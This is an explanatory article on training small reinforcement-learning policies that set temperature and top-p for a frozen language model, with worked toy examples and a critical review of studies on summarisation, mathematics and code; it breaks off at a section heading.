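# Using reinforcement learning to tune how language models sample text, for factuality and readability

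## How a language model picks each word, and where a reward can enter

A language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Decoding turns these probabilities into text. A rule picks one token, the program appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until an end marker comes up or the text reaches a length limit. In most systems, the rule and its settings stay the same for every prompt and every token.

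Reinforcement learning can tune that step. It is a family of methods for learning from a score instead of from correct examples, and the score can be any number that a program or a person assigns to a finished text. For factuality, the score might be the share of an answer's claims that a source document supports. For readability, it might be an estimate of the school grade a reader would need to understand the text. Training a model to predict likely text guarantees neither factuality nor readability, because likely text can be false or hard to read.

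### From logits to a token

For each token in its vocabulary, the model computes a raw score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

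Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at every step, but this may not produce the most likely text. Suppose the most likely first token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.4, while the second most likely first token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks the first pair, which has probability 0.24, although the second has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial texts at once and returning the one with the highest total probability. It needs more computation as the number of texts it keeps grows.

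*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) found that the most probable text is not the best text for open-ended writing. In one example, GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from that year, continued a news story about unicorns. Under beam search, it repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, because each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable. Drawing tokens at random from the full distribution produced gibberish instead. The paper attributes this to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens, each very improbable but together probable enough to be drawn regularly. Translation and summarisation suffer less from repetition because the input determines much of the output.

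The usual remedies reshape the distribution before sampling or cut off its tail. Temperature scaling reshapes it by dividing the logits by the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy logits become 4, 2 and 0, and the first token's probability rises to 0.867. At a temperature of 2, it falls to 0.506. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws the next token from them. Its weakness is that k is fixed, while the number of reasonable next tokens varies. There may be one or two after "the capital of France is" and hundreds after "she opened the door and saw a". Top-p sampling, which Holtzman's team introduced as nucleus sampling, instead keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 0.8 and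 temperature at 1, the first token in the toy example has a probability of only 0.665, so top-p sampling also keeps the second, which brings the total to 0.910. It drops the third and rescales the other two to 0.731 and 0.269.

Min-p sampling sets its cut-off relative to the top token. As Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define it, a token survives if its probability is at least a base value times that of the likeliest token, and they recommend a base between 0.05 and 0.1. Here are the rules side by side on the toy vocabulary:

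| Rule | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 |
| Temperature 1, top-k of 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.8 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5, top-p of 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, min-p of 0.1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
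| Temperature 0.5, min-p of 0.1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |

When a policy controls both temperature and top-p, the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token alone has a probability above 0.8, so a top-p of 0.8 makes decoding greedy, and small changes to the temperature then have no effect.

The choice of rule matters much more at high temperatures. In an example from Nguyen's team, a model completes a sentence saying that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of something. At temperature 1 the model gives "light" a probability of 98.3%. At temperature 3 that falls to 34.4%, and top-p still allows "water" and "moisture", while min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model Mistral 7B scored 0.7% with top-p and 18.4% with min-p at temperature 1.5. At 0.7, top-p scored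 36.1% and min-p 35.2%, a difference within the margin of error, and both scores were far better than either score at 1.5. Somebody who wants correct answers and can lower the temperature therefore gains little from min-p, the newer rule. Researchers keep proposing other rules. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) presents one and tests it at temperatures as high as 10, well above the range suited to factual writing.

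### Learning from a score

Text generation fits the vocabulary of reinforcement learning fairly directly. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, and the action as the next token. The policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state, which in ordinary text generation is the language model itself. The reward is the score, which is usually given once, when the text ends, and is zero at every earlier step.

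A value function is a learned estimate of the final reward that a half-written text will receive. The advantage of an action is how much more reward it leads to than the average from the same state. If summaries that begin a certain way receive 0.6 on average, and one continuation receives 0.8, that continuation has an advantage of 0.2.

*CPGD* (2025) also describes a coarser framing than the token-by-token one, in which the prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the episode ends after one step. Much of the practical work on language models tends to use this framing because the scores apply to whole answers.

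Ordinary neural network training uses differentiation. The program computes how a tiny change in each parameter would change the error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Training on a score for a finished text makes this difficult for two reasons. First, the scorer may not have a useful gradient. BLEU, the standard automatic metric for translation, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference, and this count changes in whole steps rather than smoothly. Using a neural network as the scorer solves this problem but not the second, which is that sampling turns smooth probabilities into one definite token. A tiny change in the parameters therefore nearly always leaves the text the same, and occasionally replaces a whole word.

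The way round is to work with the average score instead of the score of one text. For given parameters θ, every possible text has some probability, and the expected reward J(θ) is the sum over all texts of probability times score. The scores in that sum are constants. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and they change smoothly. Nobody can carry out the sum, since 20-word sentences over a vocabulary of 10,000 words already number 10⁸⁰, but some calculus turns its gradient into an average that sampling can estimate:

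∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Aₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π is the policy with parameters θ, sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at step t, Aₜ is the advantage, and E is the average over texts sampled from the policy. The term ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen action more likely. A positive advantage moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the full derivation. The scorer only has to supply a number, so it can be a script, a fact-checking pipeline or a panel of readers.

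In the toy example, if sampling at temperature 1 produces the second token and that token has an advantage of 1, the gradient for the three logits is −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090. The update raises the sampled token's logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities.

Scoring a whole answer at once makes the gradient estimate noisy. If a 300-token answer contains one false date, REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, applies the same score to every token, including those in the accurate sentences around the date. It takes many samples to distinguish the effect of the false date from that of the surrounding text. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, reduces the noise without biasing the gradient, which is why the formula uses an advantage instead of the raw reward.

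*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), one of two refinements of this idea that recur throughout the literature. PPO reuses each batch of samples for several updates but clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, for instance to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that pushing the ratio past the limit doesn't improve the objective. On seven simulated robot-control tasks, the clipped version averaged 0.82 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, while the same objective without clipping or any penalty averaged −0.39.

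Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops PPO's value function, which is typically a network about as large as the policy and is trained alongside it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt, 64 in the original work. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### Settings, probabilities or weights

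A reward can change what a language model writes through the sampling settings, through the token probabilities, or through the model's own weights.

When reinforcement learning adjusts only the sampling settings, the language model is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change. Instead, a small network called a sampling policy learns to choose a temperature, a top-p value or a whole preset, either once per prompt or at every token. The action is now a setting, and the random draw of the token becomes part of the environment. Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) frame the problem this way in *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*. They point out that truncation rules such as top-k and top-p are hard to combine with the usual policy gradient, because they change which tokens are possible. A token that the rule has cut has probability zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. When the action is the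 setting, the gradient uses the probability that the sampling policy gave to that setting, so the tokens with zero probability do not cause a problem.

In principle this route needs access only to the settings, which a hosted service may allow even when it keeps the model's internals closed. The published policies also need data from inside the model. Those from Su's group take as input the frozen model's prompt embedding or its hidden states, the internal vectors from which it computes its logits. The policy in *Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses the hidden states, the 50 highest logits, the length of the text so far and a measure of how spread out the next-token distribution is. Neither design would work unchanged with a service that only accepts a temperature and returns text.

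Temperature never changes the order of the tokens, and truncation only removes them from the bottom, so no setting can make the third toy token more likely than the first. If the model ranks a wrong date above the right one, a sampling policy can make the wrong date nearly certain or leave the right one some chance, but it cannot make the right date the more likely one at that step. It can still help indirectly by affecting which earlier tokens are chosen, because the model's ranking of the dates depends on them.

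Changing the token probabilities removes that limit. A second component scores the candidate tokens, and the program adds a bonus or penalty to their logits before it samples. Adding 3 to the third toy token's logit raises its probability from 0.090 to 0.665. In the methods that matter most for factuality and readability, a value function sets the adjustment, so a token gains or loses probability according to the reward the text is likely to earn after it. The result is a reward-tilted distribution. The language model stays frozen here too, but the program needs the model's logits at every step, at least for the leading candidates, and scoring the candidates takes extra computation.

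Most reinforcement learning on language models changes the weights. In the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Lambert describes it, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training shifts the language model's weights towards answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the original, keeps the model near its starting point. It is partly meant to limit over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising after real quality has begun to fall. This approach requires access to the weights and the hardware to train them. It is also harder to undo, because an operator can switch off a sampling policy or a token scorer between requests but has to replace a fully retrained model with the original.

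Few studies have trained a sampling policy directly on factuality or readability, so much of the relevant evidence comes from the other two routes. That evidence does not necessarily apply to sampling policies, because a gain from new weights may come from a changed ranking of tokens, which no temperature setting can produce.

### Work before 2020

Both retraining against a metric and steering a frozen model predate today's large models. Translation and summarisation models used to learn to predict each word from a correct beginning, but in use they had to continue from their own earlier words, and researchers judged their whole outputs with BLEU or with ROUGE, a similar overlap metric for summaries. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) therefore used the metric itself as the reward. Plain REINFORCE, starting from a random policy,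 never converged in reasonable time, so the team first trained the model conventionally, then applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and gradually extended it to earlier words. With greedy decoding, ROUGE-2 on headline writing rose from 13.01 to 16.22, and BLEU on German–English translation from 17.74 to 20.73. The gains did not carry over between metrics. A headline model trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, below the 8.16 of the conventionally trained one. *Trainable Greedy Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (Gu, Cho and Li, 2017) left the translation model frozen and trained a small network, with a single hidden layer of 32 units, to adjust the model's hidden state at each step so that greedy decoding would score better. The extra computation was negligible. With BLEU as the target, BLEU went up, but perplexity, which measures how improbable the model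 finds a text, often got worse. This is the closest early work to a sampling policy, although it requires changing the hidden state, which isn't possible with access only to sampling settings or logits. A follow-up, *A Stable and Effective Learning Strategy for Trainable Greedy Decoding* (2018), fitted such networks to convolutional and Transformer models as well. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports a result from the same period in which BLEU gains from reinforcement learning did not show up when people judged the translations.

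That result affects the order of the work. Someone who wants to tune decoding for accuracy or readability first decides what the policy will control and how to train it. They then design the rewards, for factual accuracy and then for readability, since training will raise whatever the rewards measure. Once the score starts to climb, they watch for the point where it stops reflecting real quality. Finally, they compare the policy with simpler options, above all a static baseline, which uses one well-chosen set of sampling settings for everything, and best-of-n, which samples n complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

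## Training a policy that sets temperature and top-p for a frozen model

A sampling policy is small, typically a network of two or three layers. Training it is a loop:

1. The program takes a prompt, runs the frozen model on it, and passes some of the model's internal numbers to the policy.
2. The policy assigns a probability to each setting on its menu, and the program draws one.
3. The model writes with that setting. Depending on the design, it writes either the whole answer or a single token, after which the policy chooses again.
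4. When the answer ends, a scorer gives it a reward.
5. The program compares the reward with a baseline. If the answer did better than the baseline, the settings behind it become more likely for similar inputs, and if it did worse they become less likely.

During training, the program has to sample settings randomly from the policy, because if it always used the most likely setting, it would never test the others. After training, it can keep sampling or always use the most likely setting.

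### One choice per prompt or one per token

Choosing one setting per prompt is a contextual bandit problem. In a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, a player tries several arms with unknown average payouts to find the best one. In the contextual version, the payouts depend on something the player can see before choosing, which here is the prompt. Each choice earns one reward and has no effect on the next prompt.

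*AdaReasoner* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy of this type with REINFORCE. The policy uses an embedding of the question to choose a temperature, a number of reasoning steps and the wording of the reasoning instruction, so any gain may come from the wording rather than the sampling. The team left out top-p because they consider tuning it together with temperature bad practice. Their analysis also supports keeping the number of options small. The average loss from not yet knowing the best option has an upper bound that grows with the square root of |A| ln |A| / K, where |A| is the number of options and K is the number of trials. |A| ln |A| is about 11 for six options and about 935 for 180, so the larger set needs far more trials to make the bound small.

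Choosing a setting at every token is a sequential problem. An unlikely word sampled at a high temperature stays in the text and changes the distribution of everything after it, so the value of a setting depends on what comes later. Formally, this is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads from one state to another with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The full state is the prompt and the text so far. Su and colleagues call their version partially observable because the policy receives only a compressed form of that state, consisting of the model's latest hidden state and the number of tokens left.

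Choosing the settings more often during an answer makes learning harder, because the noise in the gradient estimate grows roughly with the square root of the number of choices. It is about 17 times larger for 300 choices than for one. A per-token policy is also harder to implement because it has to run inside the generation loop, whereas a per-prompt policy keeps the same settings throughout the answer and so works with standard fast-generation software.

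A component that sets sampling parameters can also be trained without reinforcement learning on a task reward. According to *TempQuant* (2026), AutoDeco learns from reasoning traces that reach correct answers. Latent preference optimisation learns from preferences between sampled outputs.

### Why the gradient needs only the chosen setting

Let sₜ be the policy's input at step t, aₜ the setting it chooses, and yₜ the token that the model then produces. For a given prompt, the probability of a whole run is a product over the steps:

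P(run) = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) · q(yₜ | text so far, aₜ)

Here π is the sampling policy, with parameters θ, and q is the frozen model's distribution after temperature and top-p have reshaped it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Since θ appears only in π, the q terms disappear when we differentiate:

∇ log P(run) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

For a given temperature and top-p, the frozen model's token probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters, so training does not have to differentiate through the language model or the top-p cut-off. A per-prompt policy has only one term in this sum.

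Suppose a policy can choose a temperature of 0.3 or 1.0. It computes a raw score for each, both scores start at 0, and a softmax gives each temperature a probability of 0.5. The program draws 0.3, and the answer earns a reward of 0.8. The baseline, which might be the recent average reward, is 0.5, so the advantage is 0.3. For a softmax, the derivative of the log-probability is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with respect to the chosen temperature's score and −0.5 with respect to the other's. With a learning rate of 1, the scores become 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and −0.15. The new probability of choosing 0.3 is

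e^0.15 / (e^0.15 + e^−0.15) = 1.162 / 2.023 ≈ 0.574

If the program draws 0.3 again and gets the same reward, the probability rises to 0.635. Real training uses much smaller learning rates, because a single score of 0.8 could be luck.

In the same example, the baseline makes the first step favor the better temperature whichever one is drawn. Suppose that answers at a temperature of 1.0 get a reward of 0.2. Drawing 1.0 on the first step then gives an advantage of −0.3, which lowers that temperature's score and again leaves 0.3 with a probability of 0.574. Without the baseline, drawing 0.3 would raise its probability to 0.690, but drawing 1.0 would lower it to 0.450, because any positive reward raises the probability of whichever temperature the program drew. The average change in the scores is the same with or without the baseline, but without it half of the first steps make the better temperature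 less likely.

A policy can also choose from a continuous range. The network outputs the centre of a bell curve, the program draws a number from the curve, and a fixed formula maps that number into the allowed range. If the centre is 0, the variance is 1 and the draw is 0.5, the derivative of the draw's log-probability with respect to the centre is 0.5. With a step size of 1, an advantage of 0.3 then moves the centre to 0.15. If the formula is a sigmoid scaled to temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, the temperature at the centre rises from 0.70 to about 0.74.

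### What no setting can do

If token i has a higher logit than token j at some decoding step (zᵢ > zⱼ), then after division by a temperature T the ratio of their probabilities is exp((zᵢ − zⱼ)/T), which is above 1 for every positive T. Top-p removes the least likely tokens first, so it never removes i while keeping j. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, which leaves the ratio between any two of them unchanged. So no combination of temperature and top-p can make j more likely than i at that step.

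*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) gives a short proof of the part about temperature, and *A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) notes that the ranking stays the same even if the scaling varies with the context. A better-informed policy therefore has the same limit as a fixed setting. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) adds that temperature also cannot produce many distributions that have the right order, because it multiplies all the gaps between log-probabilities by the same factor. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the equal gaps stay equal, so no temperature can produce probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1.

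A per-token policy can reverse which of two whole texts is more likely without changing how tokens rank at any step. In the earlier example, one first token has probability 0.6 and a best continuation of 0.4, and the other has probability 0.4 and a continuation of 0.9, so the two texts have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.36. If the policy uses a temperature of 0.25 for the first token and 1 for the second, the first-token probabilities become 0.835 and 0.165, and those of the texts become 0.334 and 0.148. In the same way, a sampling policy could make the model more likely to start a sentence that it will finish correctly.

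However, the effect of these settings on whole texts is hard to predict. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) gives an example in which raising the per-token temperature makes the distribution over whole texts less diverse, because an early token can lead to a part of the distribution with less variety.

The importance of this limit depends on how often the model ranks the wrong token first. *A Model Can Help Itself* compared a model at 240 points in generated text before and after it had trained on its own reasoning, and the top token had clearly changed at only seven of them. Even a few changes may matter, since a single token may make a date wrong. The study did not try to attribute the gain in accuracy to those seven changes.

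*The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski, 2026) derives the decoder that maximises the chance of passing a check, subject to a minimum of diversity and a maximum of implausibility. This decoder multiplies each token's probability by a factor that depends on how likely the text is to pass if it continues from that token, and then applies a temperature. Ordinary temperature sampling comes close to this optimum when the model's average log-probability for a text rises and falls with the text's correctness. That may be roughly true for facts the model knows well. It is less clear why log-probability should track readability, since a dense technical sentence can be just as probable as a plain one.

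### A per-token policy for summaries

Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a per-token policy on summarisation with two small frozen models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-0.5B. The models summarised book chapters (the BookSum dataset), how-to articles (WikiHow) and scientific papers.

At each token, the policy receives the hidden states, the logits, the text length and the entropy of the next-token distribution. Entropy is −Σ p log p, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. For the three-token example, it is 0.83 at a temperature of 1 and 0.44 at 0.5. A two-layer network with a hidden size of 256 turns these inputs into two bell curves, from which the program draws a temperature between 0.2 and 1.2 and a top-p between 0.8 and 1.0. The network adds negligible computation per token compared with the language model's own.

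The team trained the policy with PPO, on 100 prompts per run. They clipped the probability ratio to within 0.2 of 1, weighted the value function's error by 0.5, and added a bonus of 0.01 times the policy's entropy to encourage exploration. To estimate advantages, they used a discount factor of 0.99 and a λ of 0.95. λ sets how much the estimates rely on later rewards rather than on the value function's predictions.

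With this recipe's discount factor of 0.99, when the reward arrives only at the end, a choice made 300 tokens earlier gets credit for about 5% of it. An early false statement can mislead a reader as badly as a late one, so a discount factor of 1 seems a better fit for a factuality reward, although it adds noise to training.

The reward had five parts:

- ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference summary, with a weight of 0.5
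- a penalty for straying from an ideal length based on the source, with a weight of 0.2
- a bonus for using the source's longer words (more than four characters), with a weight of 0.1 and a cap
- a penalty when more than 30% of the words are repeats
- a penalty of 0.05 when the summary has no sentence-ending punctuation

The program then rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. None of these parts measures whether a statement is true or how hard the text is to read. For example, a summary that swaps the buyer and the seller in a takeover keeps its whole coverage bonus. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) similarly criticizes bandit methods for decoding because they often rely on hand-made rewards that capture quality imperfectly.

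These are the main results, on the reward that the policy trained on:

| Model and source | Greedy | Fixed temperature 0.3 | Policy | Policy against greedy | Policy against 0.3 | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite, how-to articles | 0.333 | 0.369 | 0.390 | +17% | +6% | +23% |
| Granite, scientific papers | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 | +60% | +28% | −4% |
| Granite, book chapters | 0.147 | 0.212 | 0.277 | +88% | +31% | +22% |
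| Qwen, how-to articles | 0.114 | 0.140 | 0.204 | +79% | +46% | −44% |
| Qwen, scientific papers | 0.154 | 0.174 | 0.226 | +47% | +30% | +54% |
| Qwen, book chapters | 0.014 | 0.083 | 0.147 | +950% | +77% | +57% |

The abstract that the ICLR conference lists under the title *Adaptive Decoding via Test-Time Policy Learning for Self-Improving Generation* reports gains over greedy decoding of "up to +88%" for Granite and +79% for Qwen. The 88% gain is a rise from 0.147 to 0.277. For the same result, the gain over the fixed temperature of 0.3 is only 31%. On Granite's book chapters, switching from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.3 gave half of the policy's improvement. Across the six rows, the share ranged from 28% to 63%.

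The percentages also depend on where the rescaled reward has its zero. If the zero were 0.2 lower, every score would be 0.2 higher, and the same improvement of 0.130 would be 37% instead of 88%. The 950% in the last row comes from dividing by a score close to zero.

The only fixed temperature in the comparison was 0.3, which is low. The middle of the policy's range is a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9, so the policy might have won by sampling at a higher temperature than the baseline, without adapting its settings to the text. A fixed temperature of 0.7, or settings drawn at random from the same range, would have tested this. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (Kong and Lin, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Its method, which does not use reinforcement learning, picks one temperature per prompt based on the type of conversation. On a test of social interactions,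 it scored 0.802, which was significantly better than fixed temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 but not significantly better than 0.7, which scored 0.780. It clearly beat 0.7 on a test of following open-ended instructions.

In two of the six runs by Bhardwaj's team, the reward fell between the first and last checkpoints. The larger fall, 44%, was in the run that produced the headline +79% result. That policy still finished well ahead of greedy decoding, so its lead probably didn't come from training. The paper describes the changes during training as "generally modest but positive", which does not fit this run.

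To see which parts of the reward mattered, the team retrained the Granite policy on scientific papers with six versions of it:

| Reward | Greedy | Fixed temperature 0.3 | Policy | Policy against 0.3 | Change during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L only | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.169 | −1% | +15% |
| ROUGE-L, length and repetition | 0.335 | 0.400 | 0.448 | +12% | −5% |
| All parts except coverage | 0.219 | 0.275 | 0.349 | +27% | +25% |
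| All parts, softer repetition penalty | 0.431 | 0.462 | 0.503 | +9% | +7% |
| All parts, sigmoid rescaling | 0.302 | 0.323 | 0.382 | +18% | −4% |
| All parts | 0.220 | 0.275 | 0.353 | +28% | −4% |

Each row uses its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a row. With ROUGE-L as the only reward, the policy did no better than the fixed temperature. ROUGE-L is also the only part of the reward that compares the summary with one written by a person. The gains appeared once the reward included things that a simple rule can count, such as length and repetition. Greedy decoding is known to cause repetition, and raising the temperature is a well-known fix. Bhardwaj's team read the table as evidence that a good reward needs several parts. It is at least as good evidence that the policy learned to avoid repetition and hit a target length, and it does not show that the summaries improved in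 any other way. No people rated the summaries, and the team did not measure factual accuracy or readability.

The experiment does show that a small network can set temperature and top-p at every token and learn from a score given at the end of the text, without any change to the language model.

### Policies for mathematics and code

Su and colleagues worked on problems where a program can check the answer, so their reward is much harder to dispute. They trained a per-prompt policy and a per-token policy, mainly on Qwen3-4B. Their benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics problems) and CodeContests (programming problems).

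The per-prompt policy chooses among six sampling settings, which the team selected from 180 combinations of temperature, top-k, top-p and min-p. They added settings one at a time, each time taking the one that solved the most problems that the settings already chosen had not solved. Picking the six with the highest average scores would tend to produce near-duplicates. For example, suppose that one setting solves problems 1 to 6, another solves 1 to 5, and a third solves only 7 and 8. The two with the highest averages together solve six problems, while the first and third solve eight. For MATH, the six selected settings had temperatures from 0.75 to 1.25, and five of them had a top-p of 0.9.

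This method has a weakness when the reward varies from sample to sample. Running one setting six times also solves more problems than running it once, so some of the apparent variety among six different settings may be luck. Drawing several samples per setting for each prompt would help separate luck from real differences between settings.

Besides the prompt embedding, the policy can receive the number of answers the program is allowed to generate. Variety is useful when the program has eight attempts and only one has to pass the checker, but it is a risk when there is only one attempt. Accordingly, the reward is 1 if any of the allowed answers is correct.

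The next table gives the results on MATH. Pass@k is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct, and "mixed prompts" means 30% of the prompts also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Su's own figures each have a margin of error of about 1.2 points.

| Test | Best fixed setting | TURN | Policy without budget | Policy with budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 71.70 | 72.72 | 72.60 | 72.90 |
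| Pass@1, mixed prompts | 72.10 | – | 73.60 | 74.20 |
| Pass@8 | 76.70 | 76.96 | 78.30 | 78.46 |
| Pass@8, mixed prompts | 77.10 | – | 78.80 | 79.80 |

With one answer per problem, the policy scored 1.2 points higher than the best fixed setting with ordinary prompts and 2.1 points higher with mixed prompts. The 1.2-point gain is within the margins of error. On the larger Qwen3-8B, the gain with ordinary prompts was 0.8 points. The policy gained more on programming problems. On CodeContests with mixed prompts, its Pass@1 was 19.7%, compared with 14.8% for the stronger baseline, an even mixture of the six settings. Giving the policy the budget did not always help. On CodeContests with eight answers and ordinary prompts, it scored 23.1% with the budget and 26.1% without it.

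The policy carried over somewhat to new problems. With a policy trained on MATH, the frozen model scored 71.1% in reasoning mode on AIME 2025, a harder competition. The 65.6% comparison figure comes from Qwen's technical report, not from a rerun under the same conditions, so the policy may not account for all of the difference.

**TURN, a rule that needs no training.** The second column of results is a reason to hesitate before training a per-prompt policy. In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, Du, Yang and Welleck (2025) proposed TURN, which chooses one temperature for a model and a task without needing correct answers, rewards or a policy. The program generates sample answers at temperatures of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and computes the average entropy of the next-token distributions at each one. The entropy rises slowly at first, then sharply. TURN picks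 the temperature at which the curve of the entropy's logarithm changes from bending downwards to bending upwards. It adds 0.1 when the program will keep the best of several answers.

The sudden rise in entropy marks the point where the text starts to become incoherent. A higher temperature flattens every distribution, so some rise is inevitable. But when Du's team fed the model text from greedy decoding and measured the entropy at the same high temperatures, it stayed low. Most of the jump therefore came from the sampled text, in which one bad token makes another more likely.

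Du's team tested 13 models on MATH and 13 on the programming benchmark MBPP, with 128 answers per problem. On average, TURN came within about half a percentage point of the best temperature from a full search, and about 40 sample answers were enough for it to choose well. A fixed temperature of 0.7 lost 1.15 points and a fixed 0.3 lost 7.1. These figures do not transfer directly to writing a single summary, because making many attempts per problem favours high temperatures. Still, 0.3 was the only fixed temperature that Bhardwaj's team tried, and the gap between 0.3 and 0.7 shows how much that choice can matter.

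In the comparison by Su's team on MATH, TURN scored 72.72 and the trained policy 72.90 with one answer per problem, a difference far too small to be meaningful. With eight answers, the policy led by 1.5 points. Factual writing systems usually return a single answer, and for that use the MATH results give almost no reason to prefer a trained per-prompt policy to the TURN rule.

The per-token policy chose from four temperatures: 0 (greedy), 0.5, 1.0 and 1.25. Training with plain REINFORCE was unstable until the team removed prompts with very sparse or noisy rewards and excluded from the update every token to which the model gave a probability above 0.95.

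Leaving out those tokens helps because the policy's choice rarely changes which token the model writes, but the update would still reinforce or discourage that choice based on the final result. For example, if the top token has a probability of 0.96 at a temperature of 1 and one alternative has the other 0.04, the top token's probability is 0.998 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.927 at 1.25. Most tokens in ordinary prose are less predictable than those in a calculation, so the threshold may need adjusting for other tasks.

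| Prompts | Greedy | Policy without budget | Policy with budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3 | 78.0 | 80.8 |
| Mixed | 72.1 | 78.0 | 82.3 |

These are Pass@1 scores on MATH, and the budget is now the number of tokens left in the answer. The gains of 9.5 and 10.2 points are several times those of the per-prompt policy and well outside the margins of error of 1.0 to 1.3 points.

The team tested whether a simple rule, such as a low temperature when the model is confident and a high one when it is not, could match the full policy. They trained a policy whose only input was the entropy of the next-token distribution, and it scored 72.0, about the same as greedy decoding. The full policy chose greedy decoding most of the time. It tended to be near-greedy on low-entropy tokens and to keep more randomness on high-entropy ones, but the team found no simple rule that accounted for its choices.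 The gain must therefore come from information in the hidden states or the token budget.

The only baselines in this test were greedy decoding and an even mixture of the four temperatures. The test did not include TURN or a single tuned temperature with top-p. Those baselines probably would not have closed the nine-point gap, since in the per-prompt tests on the same benchmark the best fixed setting reached only 71.7 and TURN 72.7.

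With ordinary prompts, one answer from the per-token policy was correct for 80.8% of the problems, while eight answers at the best fixed setting included a correct one for only 76.7%. This is possible, because varying the temperature within an answer can make some texts much more likely than a fixed setting does. But it is surprising, because the policy chose from ordinary temperatures, could not change the ranking of any token, and would have had to find correct answers to problems that eight ordinary attempts missed. An effect this large needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

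The closest thing to a cross-check, *AutoCRAT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests much smaller gains. Luo's team also added a small controller to a frozen Qwen3-4B, and trained it offline on recorded answers, without reinforcement learning. The controller sets both the temperature and the number of tokens the model may use for reasoning. Like Wang's team, they left top-p alone because its interaction with temperature makes the results hard to interpret. When the controller could change only the temperature, it beat a fixed temperature of 0.6 by 0.2 points on school mathematics, 0.4 on science questions and 1.5 on programming.

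Luo's team also varied how often the full controller could act. Changing the settings at every token gave lower accuracy on all three benchmarks than changing them only at natural breaks, such as the end of a sentence or a reasoning step. On programming problems, accuracy was 68.7% with changes at every token and 71.0% with changes at natural breaks. This suggests that the best interval may lie between a token and a whole answer, though it does not refute the result from Su's team, because the two studies differ in their tasks, inputs and training methods. For factual writing, a sentence is a natural interval to try because it often contains one checkable claim. A 300-token answer has perhaps 15 sentences, so a reinforcement learner would have to assign credit among 15 choices instead of 300.

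## Other ways to learn a sampling policy

The policies from Su's and Bhardwaj's teams learn by policy gradient from a numerical reward, on top of a frozen language model. A policy can learn from comparisons between pairs of answers, or from example texts, rather than from a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning can also train the model's weights together with the policy. In diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right, a sampling policy instead chooses which gaps in the text to fill next.

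### Learning from pairs of answers

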